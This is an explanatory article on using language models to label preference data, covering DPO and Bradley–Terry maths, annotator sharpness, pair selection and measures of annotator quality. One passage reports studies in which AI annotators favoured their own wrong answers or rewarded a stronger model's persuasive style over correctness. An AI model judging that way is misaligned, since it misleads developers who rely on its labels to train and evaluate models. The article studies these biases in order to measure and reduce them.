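# AI Annotators for Preference Data: How Annotator Strength and the Choice of Answer Pairs Affect Label Quality

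## How a model labels preference data

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two answers and a mark on the better one. Developers of language models use it late in training, once a model can already follow instructions, to shift the model towards answers that people prefer. Paid human readers used to mark the answers, but in many current training recipes another language model does this at a small fraction of the price.

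The quality of a preference label depends on the model that made it and the two answers that model compared, both of which a developer controls.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a prompt asks why ice floats on water. Several language models, called generators, each write an answer. The generators can differ widely in ability. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 of them, with between half a billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). It also gives each generator a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest, which makes the answers more varied.

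A rule then picks two of the answers to compare, a step called pair selection. Next, the annotator, which can be a model or a person, marks one of the two as better. That answer becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected answer. In some recipes, the annotator scores every answer first, and the rule then uses the scores to pick the pair.

The rule for choosing answer pairs affects the cost of annotation because it determines how many answers the annotator must read. Melikidze and colleagues count these answers per prompt for each rule they test. The annotator reads two answers for a random pair, but all thirty in the pool when the rule looks for the best and the worst. The size rule requires no reading, because it takes one answer from a large model and one from a small model of the same family and labels the larger model's answer as chosen.

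The developer can use labelled pairs to train the student, which is the language model they want to improve, directly. Alternatively, they can use the pairs to train a reward model, which learns to score individual answers. The developer then trains the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the student towards higher scores.

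Both routes usually also use a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, to keep the student from drifting too far from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls this copy both the "reference policy" and the "reference model", and most later papers do the same. This causes confusion because people who evaluate models also use "reference model" for the one fixed model whose answers every other model has to beat. It is safer to call the frozen copy the "starting policy" and keep "reference model" for the model used in evaluation.

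### From a label to a change in the student

A label records only which answer won. To learn from it, a developer needs some account of how wins come about, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

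Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the hidden score. The left side is the probability that $y_1$ wins. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers about ice have hidden scores of 2 and 1, the first wins with probability 0.73. With scores of 2 and −1 the probability rises to 0.95, and with equal scores it is 0.5. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

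Developers train a reward model to assign scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, they compute $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, and adjust the model to minimize the average over all pairs.

The formula originally described human choices. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI labelling as replacing the probability that a human would prefer $y_1$ with the probability that an AI annotator would. How well this works depends on how closely the AI's probabilities match the human ones and how far its errors carry over into the student.

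Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the goal that reinforcement learning already had, which is to raise the expected score while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution, in which the best student $\pi$ gives each answer the probability

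$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy (papers usually write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$) and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant is very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply:

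$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d(y_w) - d(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pairs. The quantity $d(y)$ compares the student's current probability of giving answer $y$ with the starting policy's probability of giving it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the starting policy.

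The pair about ice can serve as an example, with $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the student and the starting policy are identical, so the fraction in $d$ equals 1 for both answers, both values of $d$ are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139$. The logistic function of this is 0.535, so the loss drops to 0.626. The pair's weight in the next update also drops slightly, from 0.5 to 0.465, because DPO weights each pair by how far the student still is from ranking it as labelled.

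If the annotator had marked the wrong answer, the same training would have doubled the probability of the worse answer and lowered the loss by exactly as much, so the loss does not show whether a label is wrong. The formula also has no term for how much better the chosen answer was. It is the same for two nearly equal answers as for a good answer and a terrible one, so any difference in what the student learns from the two pairs has to come from the texts themselves.

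### Scoring each answer or comparing two

An annotator can either read both answers together and pick the better one, or grade each answer separately, in which case the higher grade determines the label.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) use direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their prompt contains the task, the two answers and a request to reply "1" or "2". They take the probabilities that the annotator assigns to the two digits, without generating a reply, and convert them into a split such as 0.6 to 0.4, which carries more information than a single choice. The order of the answers affected the result, most of all with small annotators, so they ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two splits.

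Melikidze and colleagues have their annotator grade one answer at a time from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and use the mean of the four grades as the answer's score. Annotators tend to give high grades, so good answers tie when the grades are whole numbers. In their test, 14.7% of pairs tied this way. To avoid ties, they weight each grade by the probability that the annotator assigns to it, which resembles the split that Lee and colleagues use. An annotator that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 yields 4.4, while one that puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5 yields 4.1, although both would have printed "4". This eliminated the ties and raised the share of pairs in which the preferred answer got the strictly higher score from 75.4% to 76.7%.

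The two groups disagree about whether an annotator should reason in writing before it decides. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning consistently brought direct comparisons closer to human labels. Melikidze and colleagues found that it lowered their figure from 76.7% to 73.5%. In about 88% of prompts, the annotator put practically all its probability on a single grade for every aspect of both answers after reasoning, which removed the fine distinctions that the weighting needs. This is a plausible explanation for the drop, and it would apply less to a comparison that needs only a winner, but the two papers also used different annotators and tasks.

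The evidence suggests that scoring answers separately is more robust than comparing them directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) modified answers by adding features that an annotator likes but that don't improve quality. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases with direct comparisons, against 9% with separate scores. This matters for preference data because answers from a generator with an appealing style could be labelled "chosen" when their content doesn't justify it.

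*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes a middle course by showing the annotator all four answers to a prompt at once and asking it to grade each one, so that it applies the same standard to all of them. The paper compares reward models trained on these joint grades with others trained on a single overall grade per answer, which the annotator gave without seeing the other answers. Reward models trained on the joint grades were more accurate on one of four test sets (65.2% against 62.0%), and the results were nearly level on the other three. The joint grades also covered four separate aspects, so it is hard to know whether the gain came from that or from grading the answers together.

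As the pool of answers grows, comparing every pair takes increasingly more judgments than scoring each answer separately. Four answers form six possible pairs, and thirty form 435, or 870 comparisons if the model judges each pair in both orders. Thirty separate scores are enough to rank the same pool. The scores also give the quality gap between any two answers (how much better one is than the other), which a developer needs to select pairs by that gap.

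### How AI labels came to replace human ones

Training on human preferences typically took tens of thousands of labels. Miranda (2024) explains in *Hybrid preferences* that these labels are slow and expensive to collect, and that human annotators make mistakes, particularly on complex material or outside their expertise.

The AI company Anthropic was the first to replace a substantial share of human labels with AI labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles of conduct for a model to apply. They had an assistant produce two answers to each harmful prompt, asked the model in a multiple-choice question which answer better met a principle, and used its choice as the label. They used AI labels only for harmlessness, kept human labels for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier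 ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

A year after that experiment, Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels on three tasks with everything else held equal, which the earlier work had not done. For summaries, human judges preferred the student trained on AI labels to the untreated model 71% of the time, and the student trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, judges rated 88% of answers harmless from the student trained on AI labels, against 76% from the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated the price of an AI label at 6 cents and that of a human label at 67 cents. The estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and leaves out set-up costs on both sides, but it could be far off and AI labels would still be cheaper.

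Cui and colleagues then released UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI labels built from 63,967 instructions in six public collections. For each instruction, they drew four generators at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The pool deliberately includes models of several sizes from the same families, so that polish is less closely tied to model strength. If every polished answer came from a strong model, an annotator or a student could mistake polish for quality. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on the four aspects listed above, following written criteria and giving a reason for each grade. The dataset contains 255,864 graded answers and about 340,000 pairs.

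People still label some preference data. Miranda and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built a system that sends some pairs to people and the rest to a model. On one dataset, a mix with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI annotators also came to be used to evaluate finished models, so the same type of model may now label a model's training data and then evaluate the trained model.

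### The Tülu 3 recipe

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presents the standard form of the pipeline today, with all data and code published. It adapts UltraFeedback to newer models and a larger scale. The dataset for the 8-billion-parameter student has 271,409 labelled pairs, drawn from both new prompts and prompts used earlier in the student's training.

Four models answer each prompt. They are sampled from a pool of open and proprietary models, most of them strong for the time and some with 70 billion parameters or more. OpenAI's GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 5 on the four aspects used in UltraFeedback. The answer with the highest mean grade becomes the chosen answer, and the rejected answer is drawn at random from those with a lower mean. If the four means are 4.75, 4.25, 3.0 and 2.5, the first answer is always chosen, but the gap between it and the rejected answer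 may be 0.5, 1.75 or 2.25 points, depending on the draw.

Lambert and colleagues also included pairs in which one answer comes from the student itself. Adding these pairs improved the student's average result compared with using only other models' answers. They also formed extra pairs from the same four answers to each prompt, which took UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. This brought no gain on average, but adding new prompts did help. They then trained the student with a variant of DPO that divides each logarithm by the length of the answer, to counter annotators' tendency to favour long answers.

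Work on such recipes often uses two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 Turbo annotator prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed reference model on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a correction for answer length. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct answer among four. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, one of which is scored differently because its questions have several correct answers.

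With these in place, every role in the pipeline has a concrete occupant:

| Role | In the Tülu 3 recipe for the 8B model |
|---|---|
| Generators | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct and others |
| Annotator | GPT-4o |
| Student | Tülu 3 8B, after instruction training |
| Starting policy | A frozen copy of that same model |
| Reference model | GPT-4 Turbo, when the student takes AlpacaEval 2 |

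*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) puts the cost of the GPT-4o annotation at about 10,000 dollars, or roughly four cents a prompt. That is cheap compared with human labelling but still a considerable sum for a university group. GPT-4o grades four answers to each prompt, but only two of them go into the pair, and the rejected one is picked at random.

Developers have since questioned both parts of this arrangement. Lambert and colleagues themselves found that using other annotators made only a small difference to the student. Melikidze and colleagues note that the later Olmo 3 models used no annotator and took their pairs from models of different sizes. A developer with a fixed budget can pay for a stronger annotator, or keep a cheaper one and spend the difference on choosing better pairs, but it is still unclear which improves the student more.

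## Why label accuracy depends on the gap between the two answers

Whether a stronger annotator is worth its price depends on the pairs it will label. Suppose one answer explains that ice floats because it is less dense than water, and the other claims that ice is heavier than water. Almost any annotator will label that pair correctly. If both answers give the correct explanation and one is slightly clearer, even the best annotator may do little better than chance. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model quantifies this effect.

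### Sharpness and gap

Let $d$ be the quality gap, here the difference between the two hidden scores, and let $k$ be the annotator's sharpness, meaning how strongly it responds to a given gap. The probability that it labels the pair correctly is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kd}}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, and with $k = 0$ the annotator guesses however large the gap is. Doubling the sharpness from 1 to 2 has very different effects at different gaps:

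| Quality gap $d$ | Accuracy at $k=1$ | Accuracy at $k=2$ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 59.9% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 4.5 |

The stronger annotator improves accuracy most when the gap is about 1.06, and the gain shrinks at smaller and larger gaps. At small gaps neither annotator can distinguish the answers well, and at large gaps the weaker annotator already makes few mistakes. Someone who needs a dataset with very few wrong labels may still want the stronger annotator for the easy pairs, because at a gap of 3 it cuts the error rate from 4.7% to about 0.25%.

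Sharpness and gap enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the gap improves accuracy exactly as much as doubling the sharpness. The weaker annotator reaches 88% on pairs with a gap of 2, which is what the stronger one achieves at a gap of 1. (Wider gaps also change what the student learns, which is a separate matter.)

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, fitted the same formula to real annotators, using only their choices to estimate each annotator's sharpness and each generator's quality score. In a group of eight annotators, sharpness ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. For two generators one unit apart on the fitted scale, the least sharp annotator would prefer the better one 51% of the time and the sharpest 97%. Size was a poor guide to sharpness. The least sharp annotator had 70 billion parameters,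 while one with 7 billion had a sharpness of 1.419, which corresponds to preferring the better generator 81% of the time.

A sharpness value is meaningful only relative to those of other annotators on the same scale, because doubling every quality score and halving every sharpness leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Xu and colleagues also caution that sharpness measures how decisively an annotator follows the fitted ranking, which could itself be wrong. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the fitted ranking did agree closely with the human one. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the fit took sharpness into account and 0.970 when it treated all annotators alike.

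### One annotator, two pools of pairs

Real datasets mix pairs with different gaps, and the mix can matter more than the annotator. Take one pool in which 80% of pairs have a gap of 3 and 20% have a gap of 0.2, and a second pool with the shares reversed:

| Pool | Accuracy at $k=1$ | Accuracy at $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wide gaps | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| Mostly narrow gaps | 63.0% | 67.8% |

The stronger annotator is more accurate in both pools, but by less than 5 points each time, while moving from one pool to the other changes either annotator's accuracy by about 24 points. If one developer tested the weaker annotator on the first pool and another tested the stronger annotator on the second, they would report 87% and 68%, and a reader who saw only these figures would pick the weaker annotator. Two accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same pairs or from pairs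 with similar gaps.

Conversely, annotators with the same accuracy can differ in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated annotators that all matched the human choice in exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. When the errors fell mostly on wide-gap pairs, the annotators' choices produced a much worse ranking of the texts. This follows from the formula, because wrong choices between nearly equal texts are barely surprising and tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while a wrong choice between very unequal texts indicates a real fault.

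That argument only partly applies to preference data. A ranking averages over many choices, but a training set keeps each wrong label as a separate example. But a wrong label on a near-tie trains the student towards an answer that is almost as good.

### How annotators behave on near-ties

Brocai and Becker also tested six small models on school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. Among the quarter of pairs that the teachers had ranked closest together, five of the six models repeated their choice 57 to 73% of the time. Among the quarter ranked furthest apart, the same five repeated it 90 to 97% of the time. The sixth, Gemma-3-4B, repeated its choice only 9% of the time for the closest pairs and 46% for the furthest apart.

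Work on image captions supports the same conclusion. On the captions that were hardest to tell apart, agreement was not far above chance. *CapArena* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with each other about 62 to 65% of the time on these captions, and that GPT-4o agreed with them about 56 to 57% of the time.

The evidence that a stronger annotator helps most at middling gaps is less direct. In the closest study, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked single answers to problems with known solutions, so problem difficulty has to stand in for the gap. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve problems (a correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%. The study also used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong mathematics answers,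 and GPT-4o's advantage shrank on both the easiest and the hardest problems.

One of their results fits the curve less well. On easy problems, accuracy rose steeply among the most capable checkers, where the formula predicts little room for improvement. It is reasonable to expect a hump in the middle, but its exact shape probably depends on the task.

### How steady people are

People also judge near-ties inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be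 due to chance, but it is in the direction the curve predicts. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable to use in their later tests.

If we treat each choice as a biased coin toss, we can roughly convert consistency to accuracy. Someone who picks the better answer with probability $p$, independently each time, makes the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A consistency of 68% then corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. The estimated accuracy is 85% for the "much better" subgroup and 71% for the "slightly better" subgroup. The conversion ignores the option "about the same", which counted as a change if a participant chose it on the second visit and would therefore lower the estimate. It also ignores that people may have remembered their earlier choice, which would raise the estimate.

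If a person picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, an AI annotator that always picked the better answer would agree with that person only 80% of the time. An annotator exactly as accurate as the person, with independent errors, would agree 68% of the time. Some of what looks like annotator error is therefore error in the human labels.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined why people contradict themselves. It used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language model answers, and looked at cases where the same person had rated an identical answer more than once. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The paper attributes 57% of the cases to content that gives people no basis for a stable opinion, such as a greeting in reply to a greeting. In another 32%, several legitimate standards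 pointed in different directions. For those answers, it is doubtful that there is a single true gap, because its size and even its sign depend on which standard the rater applies.

Human judgments are sometimes more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar models' answers are, annotators rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Rating the form or meaning of a pair may be easier to repeat than deciding which answer is better. Even so, a one-point shift could turn a slight preference into a tie.

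### What the curve leaves out

The formula assumes that each label is independent, but an annotator can repeat the same mistake, so asking it several times and taking the majority may not improve accuracy. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 graded 48 attempts by a weaker model at two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. If its errors had been independent, a majority vote over five gradings should have cut the seven to about one. The researchers found that voting did not solve the problem, evidently because GPT-5 kept making the same mistakes on the same proofs.

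Two flips of a weighted coin also match at least half the time, so consistency should never fall below 50%. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 9% of close pairs. Whenever its choice changed after the texts were swapped, it had picked the first text both times. On near-ties it was responding to position, which no value of $k$ can describe.

An annotator can respond only to the differences it detects, which may not reflect the real gap $d$. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned from it coherently. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that annotators were worse at ranking correct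 answers above incorrect ones on questions that the generator rarely got right, even when the mix of correct and incorrect answers shown stayed the same.

Sharpness is probably not a single number either. Xu and colleagues name this as a limit of their method, since an annotator may be sharp in one domain but not in another. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tests a version of the formula that gives each annotator a separate sharpness for each aspect of quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that annotators also judged answers to the same question by different criteria depending on which two they saw, and that writing down the criteria first reduced this substantially.

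Nobody can observe the gap $d$ directly. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators' numerical ratings of it are poorly calibrated, since two people can agree on which answer is better and still give very different scores. They propose showing an annotator two labelled pairs and asking which preference is stronger, which gives an ordering of gaps without numerical ratings.

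For these reasons, the curve is better suited to reasoning about which pairs to label than to predicting an accuracy figure. Its most serious omission is that an annotator can systematically favour the worse answer. With any positive $k$, the curve makes the better answer more likely to be chosen.

### The better model and the better answer

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration. The study used eight open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, as both generators and annotators. Pairing each generator with itself and with every other generator gave 36 pairings. The questions came from three mathematics datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice questions) and the harder part of MATH (competition problems). The annotator read two worked solutions, without the correct result, and decided whether both were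 right, both were wrong, only the first was right, or only the second was right. It judged every pair in both orders.

In the most informative cases, where exactly one solution was right, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 78% of the time on GSM8K, 66% on AQUA-RAT and 72% on MATH. Accuracy varied widely between pairs of generators. Stephan and colleagues found that it rose with the generator-level gap, the difference in average ability between the model that was right and the model that was wrong. This gap accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in accuracy ($r^2$ above 0.78).

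With Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator, individual pairings look like this:

| Generator with the right answer | Generator with the wrong answer | Dataset | Annotator correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH | 49.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 14.5% |

In each of these cases one solution was right and the other wrong, so the sample-level gap, the difference in quality between the two answers, was as clear as it can be in mathematics. Yet accuracy ranged from 95% to under 15%, depending on which model wrote the right answer. When the weaker generator was right, accuracy was often below 20%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four verdicts. The lowest figures come from only 20 to 62 samples, because weak models rarely succeed where strong ones fail,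 but the pattern holds across all the pairings.

Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and that annotators respond to the style. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on word choice or part-of-speech sequences predicted roughly 70 to 75% of the verdicts. Another explanation is that questions a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are likely to contain traps, and an annotator about as capable as the strong model may fall into the same ones. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar. Their checkers often solved the problem before judging the answer, and in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own working contained a mistake. Both explanations could be true, and the study does not separate them.

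The same annotators were very good at recognising the better model. All the large ones chose the more capable generator's answers more often in practically every pairing, and the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so in over 90% of pairings. A bias towards the stronger model helps an annotator recognise that model, but it helps much less with choosing between individual answers. When Stephan and colleagues kept only the answers that the annotator preferred, accuracy was higher than the better generator's alone by an average of 0.3 points with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 points with Qwen 2.5 14B.

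For preference data, this means the annotator's labels added almost no information beyond which generator was better. The size rule provides that information without any need to read the answers, as long as the larger model is better. In this study, however, Qwen 2.5 14B outscored the larger Llama 3.1 70B on all three datasets.

These models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. In the closest later work, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks with checkable results. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate annotators. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it preferred its own answer 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on general knowledge. Longer reasoning before the verdict made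 this less common. Because the annotators were judging their own answers, a preference for their own work may explain part of the result.

Newer annotators still match human votes better when comparing models than when comparing individual answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that people had already voted on. Agreement with the voter on individual comparisons was low, with a median kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 of them.

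Both can be true because independent errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. If its errors are independent, an annotator that is right on only 60% of comparisons will still have the better model ahead after 100 comparisons about 97% of the time. Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out, as with GPT-6 Luna, which reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 model pairs and agreed with the voters on only seven. Agreement on single comparisons is also low partly because each label is one person's vote, and people often fail to repeat their own choices.

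Preference labels don't benefit from this averaging, because each label applies to one pair of answers. An annotator's record at ranking models is therefore weak evidence that it will label pairs well. Even a test on individual answers can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which an annotator's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help an annotator choose between two answers to the same prompt.

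Coarse grades made this worse because they left 67% of the pairs tied. The annotator achieved 61% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice when it compared two answers directly, but only 21% when it graded them separately. This counts against separate grading, which Tripathi and colleagues had found more robust than direct comparison.

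## How annotator quality is measured

Landesberg's annotator looked far better on one measure than on another, which is common. Developers tend to choose an annotator by a single measure, usually how often it agrees with human labels. But annotators can rank differently depending on which measure is used and who supplied the human labels.

### Four measures on ten pairs

Raw agreement is the share of pairs in which the annotator's choice matches the human's. Cohen's kappa corrects that share for the matches expected by chance. Accuracy against verifiable answers compares the annotator's choice with a known fact, such as the correct result of a mathematics problem, instead of a human label. Order consistency is the share of pairs in which the annotator chooses the same answer after the two answers swap places.

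In the invented example below, ten prompts each have an answer A and an answer B. In pairs 7 and 8, the human readers preferred a fluent but incorrect answer. The position picker always chooses whichever answer comes first. The careful reader judges the content but sometimes changes its choice. The length picker always chooses the longer answer.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
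| Human label | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| Correct answer | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Position picker, A first | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Position picker, B first | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Careful reader, A first | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Careful reader, B first | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | B |
| Length picker, either order | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | A | B |

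Taking the verdicts with A first for the first three measures gives these results:

| Annotator | Raw agreement | Kappa | Accuracy | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position picker | 80% | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Careful reader | 70% | 0.40 | 90% | 80% |
| Length picker | 60% | 0.09 | 40% | 100% |

Raw agreement favours the position picker, which never reads the answers. Order consistency favours the length picker, which is wrong more often than right. The formula for kappa is

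$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both sides kept their own proportions of A and B but assigned them at random. The humans chose A in 80% of pairs and the careful reader in 50%, so $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and kappa is $(0.7 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.4$. For the position picker, $p_e$ is 0.8, exactly what it achieved, so kappa is 0.

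Kappa matters here because the human labels favor one answer position over the other. If the developer shuffles the answers so that the human choice comes first half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 for every annotator. Kappa is then twice the raw agreement minus one, so both measures rank annotators identically.

### Twenty-one annotators on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks from 21 models, the newest from March 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons that human experts labelled by preference, with ties allowed. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and the original RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

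On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with the human label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well annotators can tell answers apart.

However, chance agreement can't explain most of this gap. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that the human called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. A kappa of 0.49, typical of the better models, would correspond to agreement on about 66% of all pairs. So the annotators seem fairly good at picking the answer people prefer but poor at recognising ties. This is a smaller problem for preference data than the kappa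 suggests, because a wrong label on a near-tie does little harm.

The changes in rank between benchmarks are more important for someone choosing an annotator. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives the largest shift as 14). MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. A selection shows how little the two benchmarks have in common:

| Annotator | Dollars per million input tokens | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Verdicts that change with order, JudgeBench |
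|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 2.0% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.15 | 0.441 | 0.687 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.396 | 0.325 | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 25.3% |

Some of the movement in the rankings is noise. All 21 models lie within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, so neighbours are typically less than a point apart and a small difference can move a model several places. On JudgeBench the same models are spread over 60 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released over nearly two years, have kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. They clearly got better at recognising correct answers, but a developer who tested them only against human preferences would have missed the improvement. Noise in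 the human labels may partly explain why their MT-Bench kappas barely changed.

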